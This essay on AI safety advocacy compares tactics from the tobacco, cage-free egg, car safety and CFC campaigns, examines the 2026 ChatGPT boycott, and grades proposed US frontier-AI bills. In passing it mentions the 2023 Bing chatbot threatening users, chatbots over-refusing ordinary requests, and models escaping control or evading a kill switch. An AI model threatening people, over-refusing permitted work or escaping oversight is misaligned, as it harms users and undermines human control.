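An executive can be frank about the dangers of superintelligence while the company is slow to admit what its own models have done, as OpenAI was with the Medicare breach. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Campaigners can still apply the lesson from tobacco and ask what a company knew about a particular model, when it knew, and whether it released the model anyway.

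General warnings may even protect a company in court. Once cigarette packs carried warnings, tobacco companies could argue that smokers had known the risk. In the 1992 Cipollone case, the Supreme Court held that the federal law on cigarette warnings blocked many claims that the companies had failed to warn smokers after 1969. The Court still allowed claims of deliberate fraud, which is one reason the secret documents mattered so much. An AI company could likewise argue that its customers and investors knew the danger, though that defense would be weak against someone who never used its products.

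Another part of the tobacco strategy, demanding evidence before action, has survived in a different form. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, arguing that current evidence did not justify its precautions. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not at first mention.

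Demanding more evidence of danger, as the cigarette makers did, is not proof of bad faith. By 1965 the Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so people who demanded more evidence were resisting what scientists had found. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI catastrophe, and an honest person could reasonably ask for it. Advocates can test whether the request is honest by asking if the person also supports rules that would produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals of this kind. A company that demands proof of danger while keeping outside evaluators away from its models behaves much more like the cigarette makers than one that lets them in.

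### Scientists on the payroll

Cigarette companies had to pay outside scientists to make them look respectable, whereas AI companies employ many of the leading scientists in their field. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had worked for big technology companies or taken their money.

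This prestige makes the executives' warnings more believable but also makes their critics easier to dismiss. A legislator looking for an expert with no connection to the industry has few to choose from, and a company can always reply that outsiders haven't seen its latest model. Amodei is also harder to cast as a villain than a cigarette executive was. He began his September essay with the diseases that AI might cure and recalled that his father died of one that became curable a few years later.

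The companies also hire people who might otherwise campaign against them. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 and said they would put safety first. Many people who worried about AI risk supported it, some with money, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours has recommended jobs there. An employee who wants to criticise the company may have shares to lose, a duty of confidentiality and friends at work.

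Outside evaluators could end up in a similar position. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. An evaluator who does the same work at the next desk for $80,000 will sooner or later apply for one of those jobs. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have legal authority, whereas a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily. Evaluators with a legal right of entry and public funding would be harder to capture, though the pay gap would remain.

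Safety-minded employees have some power of their own. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Mowshowitz likes this but worries that some candidates mention the practice only to please Anthropic. Employees can also leave and speak publicly. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, caused a sensation in 1996 by saying on television that the company knew nicotine was addictive. An AI researcher would no longer shock anyone by saying that the technology is dangerous, but could still reveal that managers had ignored a particular test result.

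## Can a campaign win against a product that many people use and value?

An AI researcher who reveals an ignored test result may alarm the public, but many people who hear the news will keep using chatbots. In a June 2026 survey, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and about one in four used them daily (TechSpot, *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?*, 2026). ChatGPT alone had a billion monthly users in May (Sensor Tower, *State of AI 2026 Report*, 2026). Waging Nonviolence wrote in 2025 that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". Most Americans now say they are also worried about AI, but they keep using it. Tobacco campaigners had an easier task because most smokers wanted to quit.

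### Who gains and who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their gains and costs fall on a few people or on many. According to Contemporary Thinkers, he set out the full theory in the last chapter of *The Politics of Regulation*, a book he edited in 1980. The theory rests on the observation that a small group with a lot at stake usually organises, while members of a large group who each have a little at stake tend to leave the work to someone else.

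Wilson used the term client politics for policies that benefit a few people and place a small burden on everyone. *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives government spending on rivers and harbours as an example. In entrepreneurial politics, a few people bear the burden and many gain a little, as when a loophole is closed. This usually takes a determined campaigner to rouse the public against opponents who are already organised. If the benefits and burdens both fall on small groups, the two groups fight each other, which Wilson called interest-group politics. If both fall on nearly everyone, the politics are majoritarian and depend mostly on what the public thinks.

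| Restriction | Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette taxes and smoking bans | Tobacco companies, growers and smokers | Smokers who quit, non-smokers and taxpayers | Entrepreneurial |
| A ban on eggs from caged hens | Egg producers, and shoppers by a few cents | Hens, and people who care about them | Entrepreneurial |
| A carbon tax | Fossil fuel companies, and everyone who drives or heats a home | Everyone, mostly later | Partly entrepreneurial, partly majoritarian |
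| Closing a nuclear plant | Its owner, its workers and the local council | Mainly neighbours who fear an accident | Mostly interest-group |
| Compulsory tests for frontier AI | A few developers | Everyone | Entrepreneurial |
| A pause in frontier AI | A few developers, and a billion users who must wait for better models | Everyone, if it prevents a catastrophe | Partly entrepreneurial, partly majoritarian |

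The hens fit the grid badly because they can't vote or organise, so people have to act for them. Fossil fuels are hard to place because the costs of regulating them can fall on the many people who buy fuel as well as on companies. The political scientist Melnick describes people who want clean air as a large, disorganised group who would each gain a little, while the costs of regulation fall mostly on relatively few companies. But a carbon tax also raises the price of petrol. When France planned to increase fuel taxes in 2018, drivers blocked roads for weeks and the government cancelled the increase.

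AI's profits go to a few companies, its everyday benefits go to more than a billion users, and everyone bears the worst risk, including people who have never used it. Its place in the grid therefore depends on what advocates demand. Users would hardly notice a rule that made companies test their models, so advocates would mainly have to overcome the companies' opposition. A pause would require users to give something up too.

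The campaign for car safety is an encouraging precedent, because it succeeded even though almost every American household valued cars. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the car industry's safety record. General Motors had detectives investigate him, its president apologised to a Senate committee, and in September 1966 Congress passed a car safety law. Nader wanted to make cars safer rather than reduce their number, and drivers barely noticed most of the changes. They did notice when regulators required that new 1974 models not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts, and Congress abolished that rule in October 1974. Chatbot users would likewise barely notice tests before release, but a chatbot that kept refusing ordinary requests would annoy them much as the seat belt rule annoyed drivers.

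### How a cage-free campaign works

Cage-free campaigners choose a company with a well-known brand and ask it to buy only eggs from uncaged hens by a certain date. They rarely ask shoppers to give up eggs. They begin with letters and meetings. If the company refuses, they organise petitions, protests and social media criticism, and keep adding pressure until it publishes a dated pledge. Afterwards they check its progress every year and publicise failures. The Humane League's *These Household Brands Broke Their Word* (2026) names Land O'Lakes and three other companies and has a form for sending a complaint to their decision-makers.

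Campaigns for cage-free eggs ask companies for a change that costs little. Economists at the University of California, Davis, compared housing systems on a farm in the American Midwest and found that a cage-free egg cost about two cents, or 36%, more to produce. A restaurant chain that uses 100 million eggs a year would therefore pay about $2 million more. If its managers expect a campaign to cost more than that in lost sales, staff time and damage to the brand, they save money by giving in.

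By May 2024, food companies had made nearly 2,600 cage-free pledges, and 1,199 companies had completed the change, according to The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024). The latest fulfillment rate is 92% for pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, according to Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. That count included 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. About 10% of American laying hens were cage-free a decade ago, and 48% are now, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026).

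Campaigners can't take credit for all of this. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that the figures don't prove that campaigns caused the pledges, because laws against cages, which eleven American states now have, were spreading at the same time. The 92% also counts companies rather than hens, so it would overstate progress if the companies that buy the most eggs were the ones falling behind, as a reader of *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) pointed out.

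The rate leaves out pledges due in 2025, and some very large companies missed that deadline. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* (2026) reports that the supermarket chain Kroger was one of them. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, lists ten multinationals that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels met its pledge in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. Unilever, which campaigners had praised in August 2025, says it will end its global commitment. Its latest figures are 100% for Europe and North America and 7% for Asia and Oceania.

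Companies have mostly kept their promises to stop using caged eggs where campaigners were strong, farmers could supply the eggs and laws often required the change anyway. But governments can suspend even these laws when eggs become expensive, as Nevada did for 120 days in February 2025, after bird flu raised prices.

### Would the same pressure move an AI company?

The clearest difference between AI companies and egg buyers is the cost of complying. Suppose a safeguard delays a new model by three months, and the delay costs a company 5% of its $30 billion annual revenue. A campaign would have to threaten losses of $1.5 billion, 750 times the restaurant chain's bill for eggs. The cost might be even higher, because a developer that falls behind may never catch up, whereas a restaurant that switches eggs doesn't risk its whole business.

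Other requests, such as publishing test results or admitting outside evaluators, cost a company a small fraction of that amount, and several companies have agreed to hire auditors. Close competition may also help campaigners. If a three-month delay costs a company so much, it may pay a good deal to avoid losing customers or engineers to a rival. Companies are therefore most likely to grant requests that hardly slow them down, but those requests may also do the least to prevent a catastrophe.

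Customers can switch assistants fairly easily. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, but four in five had tried another, and about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. An assistant that has stored someone's files, preferences and past conversations is harder to leave.

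Giving up AI is much harder than switching chatbots. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that the heaviest users of chatbot apps in the United States almost never stop, and that those who cut back still use AI sometimes. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that a person who deletes every chatbot will still encounter AI in search engines, email, banking and phones.

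Switching between AI companies helps only if the new company is safer, or if the old one changes its behaviour to win customers back. A shopper who changes supermarkets to buy cage-free eggs pays for fewer caged hens, but a user who moves from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini is still paying a company to build frontier models.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

Users tested this in early 2026 by boycotting ChatGPT. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude without restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the government would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop doing business with it, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and it lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal and said the Pentagon had accepted similar limits (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT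 as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). The deal was worth $200 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026).

A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to leave ChatGPT, partly over immigration authorities' use of AI, and it now grew quickly. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that supporters demonstrated outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that the campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures, but a signature doesn't prove that the signer stopped using ChatGPT.

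*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports better figures from the data firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, American users deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. Deletions are normally rare, so this increase could still involve only a small share of users. If one user in 1,000 deletes an app on an ordinary day, the same jump means almost four in 1,000.

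The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, a total of about 17%. But the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend drop. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. Claude gained far more in proportion, rising from 124th place in Apple's American app store in late January to first, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

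The longer trend also suggests that the boycott had a modest effect. ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, before the Pentagon deal, according to Alberto. It was losing about two percentage points a month. By April the share was 38.1%, Apptopia reports, a loss of 2.4 points a month. If the earlier trend would have continued anyway, the boycott and everything else that happened in those three months reduced ChatGPT's share by only about one extra point. Claude's share rose from 1.5% to 13.1%, so it must also have gained from other apps. These totals don't show whether the people who left ChatGPT came back or new users replaced them. Either way, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May.

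The ChatGPT boycott did little damage to OpenAI's income. Alberto imagines 10 million people leaving, 5% of them paying $20 a month. OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, which is about 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. The other 9.5 million people were paying nothing, and a commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* wondered whether losing a free user might save the company money, though investors might worry about the loss of users.

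OpenAI still changed the contract. By 3 March Sam Altman was calling the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and renegotiating it to add explicit bans on domestic surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The new terms bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans, and agencies such as the NSA can't use it without a further change to the contract. *OpenAI changes course on Pentagon deal following backlash* notes that the terms also contain the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which leaves room for dispute. Altman told staff that the backlash had been "really painful".

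OpenAI made a concession within days even though the boycott had cost it little money, so bad publicity and unhappy staff may have mattered more than cancelled subscriptions. The concession was small, much like a company agreeing to buy better eggs, because OpenAI kept the contract. Google's employees had won a larger one in 2018, when more than 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. But companies and their customers can prepare for such pressure. A later contract with the Israeli government, Project Nimbus, bars Google and Amazon from halting service because of a boycott, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026).

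The episode is partly encouraging for AI safety advocates because *Pathways to AGI* suggests that customers rewarded Anthropic for keeping to its stated limits, which would give other companies a commercial reason to set limits too. But the users were angry about surveillance, weapons and immigration enforcement, not the chance of extinction. The historian Rutger Bregman, whom Alberto quotes, thinks boycotts work when they are narrow and easy and people have good alternatives. QuitGPT met all these conditions because it asked people to switch to a different frontier model, but a boycott of all frontier AI would meet none of them.

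### One model, many uses

AI safety advocates have to explain what would happen to patients who benefit from AI, a question campaigners against cigarettes never faced. Some of these benefits are well documented. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. The AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were also 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance.

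The software in the Swedish trial only reads mammograms. A pause on frontier models would not affect it, so the trial is a good argument against banning AI but a weak one against a pause. Advocates who say this clearly can answer the charge that they would let cancer patients die. The charge is harder to answer for general-purpose models, because the same system does both the useful and the dangerous work.

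AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A frontier model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in, and both users might type the same request. Nuclear inspectors can distinguish civilian from military uses more easily, because fuel for most power reactors contains 3–5% uranium-235 and a bomb usually needs about 90%. No comparable measurement separates a coding assistant from a tool for attacking computers.

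When a product is too widely valued to ban, a law can still forbid using it for harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the use of chlorine as a weapon but allows water companies to disinfect with it. Governments could treat cyberattacks with AI in the same way. But such a ban restrains only people who intend harm. Developers could lose control of a model while trying to build a better coding assistant, which isn't a forbidden purpose. A law against that danger would have to restrict how capable the assistant may become, and its users would lose something they want.

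### When a rival gives the model away

Pressure on a single company also achieves less if people can get a similar model elsewhere for free. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, a Chinese one, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap with models that companies keep for their own use may be larger.

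Suppose a campaign persuades an American company to withhold a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks. If downloadable Chinese models are three months behind, anyone might soon be able to get one that is just as good. Its users have no subscription to cancel, and they can often remove its safeguards with some further training. The Chinese developer may still care about its reputation, its investors and its own government, but American customers who pay it nothing have little influence over it.

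The pledge would still help, because three months would give hospitals and banks time to repair their software. They might get longer, since many open-weight developers learn from stronger models' outputs and would slow down if the leaders did.

Egg campaigns are different because every pledge helps some hens, whatever other companies do. Pledges by AI developers can also add up, but only if the risk doesn't move to other developers. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. If a campaign persuades nine of them to eliminate their risk, 1% is left. But if their customers, money and engineers then move to the tenth, and its risk grows to 10%, the campaign hasn't reduced the total risk. A law that binds every developer in a country prevents this shift within the country, but doesn't stop the risk from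 moving abroad.

### Leaving today's tools alone

Americans could give up CFCs without losing much. In the 1970s many of them switched from aerosols to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, and the government banned CFCs from most aerosols in 1978. After scientists discovered the ozone hole, manufacturers replaced the CFCs in refrigerators too, and people kept their refrigerators. AI has no such replacement. A model that was as capable as the best ones and demonstrably safe would be one, but nobody knows how to show that such a model is safe.

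The nearest thing to a substitute is the AI people already have, so campaigners can promise to leave current tools alone and oppose only superintelligence, which nobody uses yet. Waging Nonviolence compares this with the climate movement, which opposes dirty energy, not energy itself. The promise also answers a common charge of hypocrisy. TechSpot quotes Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the data company Verb, as saying of people who oppose AI that "they're using it". That is true, but a person can find a chatbot useful without wanting a far more powerful successor, just as a driver can support speed limits.

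In Wilson's terms, the promise removes most of the cost that would otherwise fall on a billion users. People usually resent losing something they have more than not getting something new. The promise also fits polls in which most Americans say they want AI to slow down but not stop.

The companies would be harder to satisfy, because their investors have paid for future models. Some patients would be too, because a person with an incurable disease might care more about a model that doesn't exist yet than about any chatbot on sale today.

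A promise to spare existing tools also gets harder to keep as time passes. At the recent pace of progress, a law passed a year from now that exempts existing tools will exempt models far more capable than today's. Campaigners could instead set the limit at today's level, but by the time the law passed, users would have become attached to models beyond it. And today's tools are part of the danger if they help build their successors, as Anthropic's apparently do.

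A consumer boycott fits this strategy badly. It would ask people to give up the tools that campaigners have promised to leave alone, and consumers cannot boycott a model that has not been built. Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence have to pressure the people who can prevent its development, such as legislators, investors, chip suppliers and engineers.

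## What exactly should an AI safety campaign demand?

Older movements often found a legible demand, meaning one that outsiders could understand, repeat and check for compliance. AI safety advocates have many demands, from the slogan "Freeze AI Now" to federal bills full of definitions, but none is simple, enforceable and strong enough all at once.

### What made earlier demands easy to follow

Randall Forsberg's nuclear freeze proposal called on two countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters didn't need to know how many warheads each side had. A complete stop was also easier to verify than a limit, because one new missile silo in a satellite photograph would have been a violation. Secret production would have been harder to detect.

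Campaigners for smoke-free workplaces had a simpler demand than AI safety campaigners do. After Ireland banned smoking in almost all enclosed workplaces in March 2004, any customer could see whether a pub was complying, and the landlord could do so overnight. Nobody had to measure the smoke or judge a ventilation system. The ban is still in force, although it didn't cover e-cigarettes, which came later.

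Opponents of CFC aerosols attacked a product that people kept in their bathrooms. Oregon passed a ban in 1975, three years before the federal one took effect, and manufacturers had other propellants. But the campaign's demand was too narrow, because aerosols accounted for only about half of American CFC use. In the 1980s, growing use in refrigerators, foams and solvents pushed world production up again, and governments eventually had to restrict the chemicals themselves.

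These cases suggest five criteria for a good demand:

1. It is easy to state, so that a stranger can repeat it after hearing it once.
2. Outsiders can check whether the target has complied.
3. It still makes sense after the technology changes.
4. A particular person or body has the power to grant it.
5. Granting it would substantially reduce the risk.

A demand can meet the first four criteria and still achieve little. Elliot Callender's warning label is short, visible and permanent, and Anthropic could add it tomorrow, but it would not make the company's models any less dangerous.

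### Pauses, bans and a freeze

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to step in if the companies would not agree. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power GPT-4 had needed, and the letter gave no test of "more powerful", so outsiders could not have told whether a rival was training a system that exceeded the limit.

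In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 100,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement names no model or number that could go out of date. It also does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how anyone would recognise superintelligence before a company had built it.

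Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with a similar aim on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to the sponsors' summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. One covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

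The bill would also pause "advanced AI development", a term the summary doesn't define. The ban would be permanent, but the pause would end once a new federal agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

The first definition requires only that a system match humans, which is a lower bar than most people probably have in mind when they hear "superintelligence". A lawyer could argue that the best models of December 2026 already qualify. The agency would also supervise the destruction of superintelligence, so the ban might cover some of today's tools, even though campaigners had presented it as sparing them. The sponsors could avoid this by requiring a system to far exceed the best humans, but such a system might be too dangerous to test, so regulators would have to act on a forecast.

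The slogan "Freeze AI Now" could mean a stop to training, to new data centres or to the sale of new products, whereas Forsberg's nuclear freeze specified what would stop. This vagueness helps with recruitment. Irreplaceable invites people to defend "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", so a nurse and an AI researcher can join the same march while wanting different laws. The vagueness becomes a problem when a legislator agrees to a freeze and asks the campaign for the text of the law.

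Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had offered a more concrete target in March 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office, presents a halt to data centre construction as a way to pause AI development. Construction is easy to see, but companies could go on improving models in existing data centres or build new ones abroad.

### What would trigger the powers in the federal bills

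*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the company released it or used it internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also want an emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

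The SAFE AI Act would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI, powers that don't depend on any one model being dangerous. CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

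Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. This is the nearest American equivalent to Europe's approval rule for GM crops, because the model would stay off the market until officials approved it. Hashim and colleagues say the act would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration has not published its own framework, so outsiders can't be sure which models it covers. A published law would at least make clear which models are covered.

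The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) relies more on thresholds. The text introduced in July defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such a model must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, also face assessments by licensed independent organisations.

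Those assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime while unsupervised, or escaped control. The bill separately defines "imminent" catastrophic risk to cover present or impending dangers. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but Hashim and colleagues say the new version still contains no binding federal safety standards.

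| Demand | Easy to state? | Checkable? | Lasting? | Who could grant it? | Would it reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023) | Yes | Poorly, as "more powerful" had no test | No | A few companies, or governments | Little, unless someone used the time well |
| Pause in principle (PauseAI) | Fairly | Yes, by reading the statement | Yes | Each chief executive | Not by itself |
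| Statement on Superintelligence | Yes | Not without an agreed test | Yes | Governments acting together | Greatly, if enforced everywhere |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Yes | Partly, once an agency has tests | Mostly | Congress and the president | Greatly at home, less if rivals continue |
| "Freeze AI Now" | Yes | Not until someone defines it | Depends on the definition | Governments | Depends on the definition |
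| SAFE AI Act | No | Mostly, by government evaluators | Mostly, as officials can update standards | Congress and the president | Perhaps a lot, if officials use the powers |
| MONITOR Act | Fairly | Yes, a model has a licence or it doesn't | Mostly | Congress and the president | Somewhat, but danger may arise before release |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Mostly, by independent assessors | Partly, because of its threshold | Congress and the president | Somewhat |

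The entries in the last column are the least certain because they assume that officials would enforce the law competently. A licensing requirement, for example, would change nothing if officials granted every application.

### Why a limit on computing power goes out of date

Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement for AI safety, thinks useful AI policies change too quickly for such a movement. He says people join a movement for its broad ideas and its specific demands, and judge it by whether it wins those demands. Changing the demands can feel like a betrayal and often splits the movement. The Brexit campaign united people with very different motives behind a single policy, but its supporters did not move easily to another cause.

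The right AI policy depends on facts that keep changing, such as how close Chinese models are to American ones and which stage of training adds most to a model's abilities. Leicht gives the example of a movement built around a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he says would now be unworkable. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation with decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. Completing 10^25 of them would take about 29 days on 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second.

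The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. When negotiators settled on this number in 2023, hardly any models exceeded it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

Training runs grew, and better methods also let developers get more out of each operation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with roughly a third of the operations set as the threshold, and V3 outscored the original GPT-4, which had probably used about twice the threshold. Developers also learned to improve a finished model's answers by letting it work on a problem for longer, and a limit on training doesn't count those operations. As a result, the threshold came to cover some unremarkable models and miss some very capable ones.

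American legislators have since preferred a higher figure. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also uses 10^26 and requires officials to review the figure at least every two years, taking better methods into account. But officials may only raise it, so new models could match today's 10^26 models using fewer operations and fall outside the law.

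Events can change the right policy as fast as engineering does. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises legislators for turning a discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks. A month after they introduced it, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face intrusion (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A campaign that has printed placards and trained volunteers to explain one rule will find it harder to change its demands than a legislator who can quickly add an amendment.

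Some of the change in policy has been political, though, which weakens Leicht's case. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, before Washington turned against regulation. Advocates then settled for transparency laws, and in December 2026 licences returned in the MONITOR Act. A group that had demanded licences throughout would have looked out of touch in 2025 but would not have had to change its demand in 2026.

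### Nobody can see the risk fall

Road safety campaigners could change which policies they demanded without losing supporters because everyone could follow the number of deaths. Leicht notes that such a measure lets a campaign move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still show that its goal is the same. In the United States, deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023.

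Advocates have no such figure for an AI catastrophe. If a law cut the chance of one from 2% a year to 1%, the chance of getting through ten years safely would rise from 82% to 90%. That is a large benefit, but ten years without a catastrophe would be the most likely outcome with or without the law. Supporters therefore couldn't use the record to show that the law had worked, and opponents could call it unnecessary.

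A visible change can mislead campaigners about whether AI has become safer. Leicht warns that if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and only used them internally, it might look like a victory and make matters worse. A campaign for a slowdown has one measurable goal, because METR and others track how fast models improve. If the length of tasks AI can complete began doubling every eight months instead of every four, campaigners could show their members a graph. The pace of improvement is related to the danger, but it could slow while a careless company was still one training run from disaster.

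### Can a simple demand lead to a detailed law?

Supporters of simple slogans can answer that a movement doesn't have to write the law. The Nuclear Freeze never became policy, but it may have encouraged arms talks that produced a different, more technical agreement. The ban on aerosols also came before the wider restrictions on CFCs. In both cases the public asked for something it could understand, and experts later negotiated the details.

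Some AI groups already work at both levels. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders in September with three minimum demands: that government, not the companies, set binding safety standards, that independent auditors evaluate advanced models, and that states remain free to pass stronger laws. Humans in Control and Public Citizen signed the letter and were also partners in the "Freeze AI Now" walkout. Their members could call for a freeze while their lobbyists asked for the three minimum demands, as long as neither audience felt deceived.

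Leicht reasonably answers that the vaguer a movement's request, the more easily politicians can satisfy it with a law that sounds right and does little. The AI Kill Switch Act shows why such a law is tempting. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Voters can easily understand this requirement, and an inspector could check it by ordering a drill. By October the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee also supported a kill switch (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). The switch would be worth having, but it works only if someone notices the danger in time, and it may not reach a copy of the model running on a computer the developer doesn't control. A legislator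 who voted for it could still tell worried constituents that the problem was solved.

Campaigners can reduce this danger by publishing a short list of what a freeze or ban must contain and grading every bill against it. Legislators would then know in advance that a kill switch alone would not earn the movement's support.

Laws can also last longer if drafters tie them to what a model can do. A rule that no company may release a model able to take over a hospital's network doesn't depend on how many operations its training took. Such a rule would still have worked after DeepSeek's savings and the shift to models that think for longer. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, makes a related case for independent verifiers who update their own methods. Capitol Releases quotes him as saying of rules that "freezing them in place won't work". The July FRONTIER text would let officials revoke a verifier's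 licence if new technology had made its methods obsolete.

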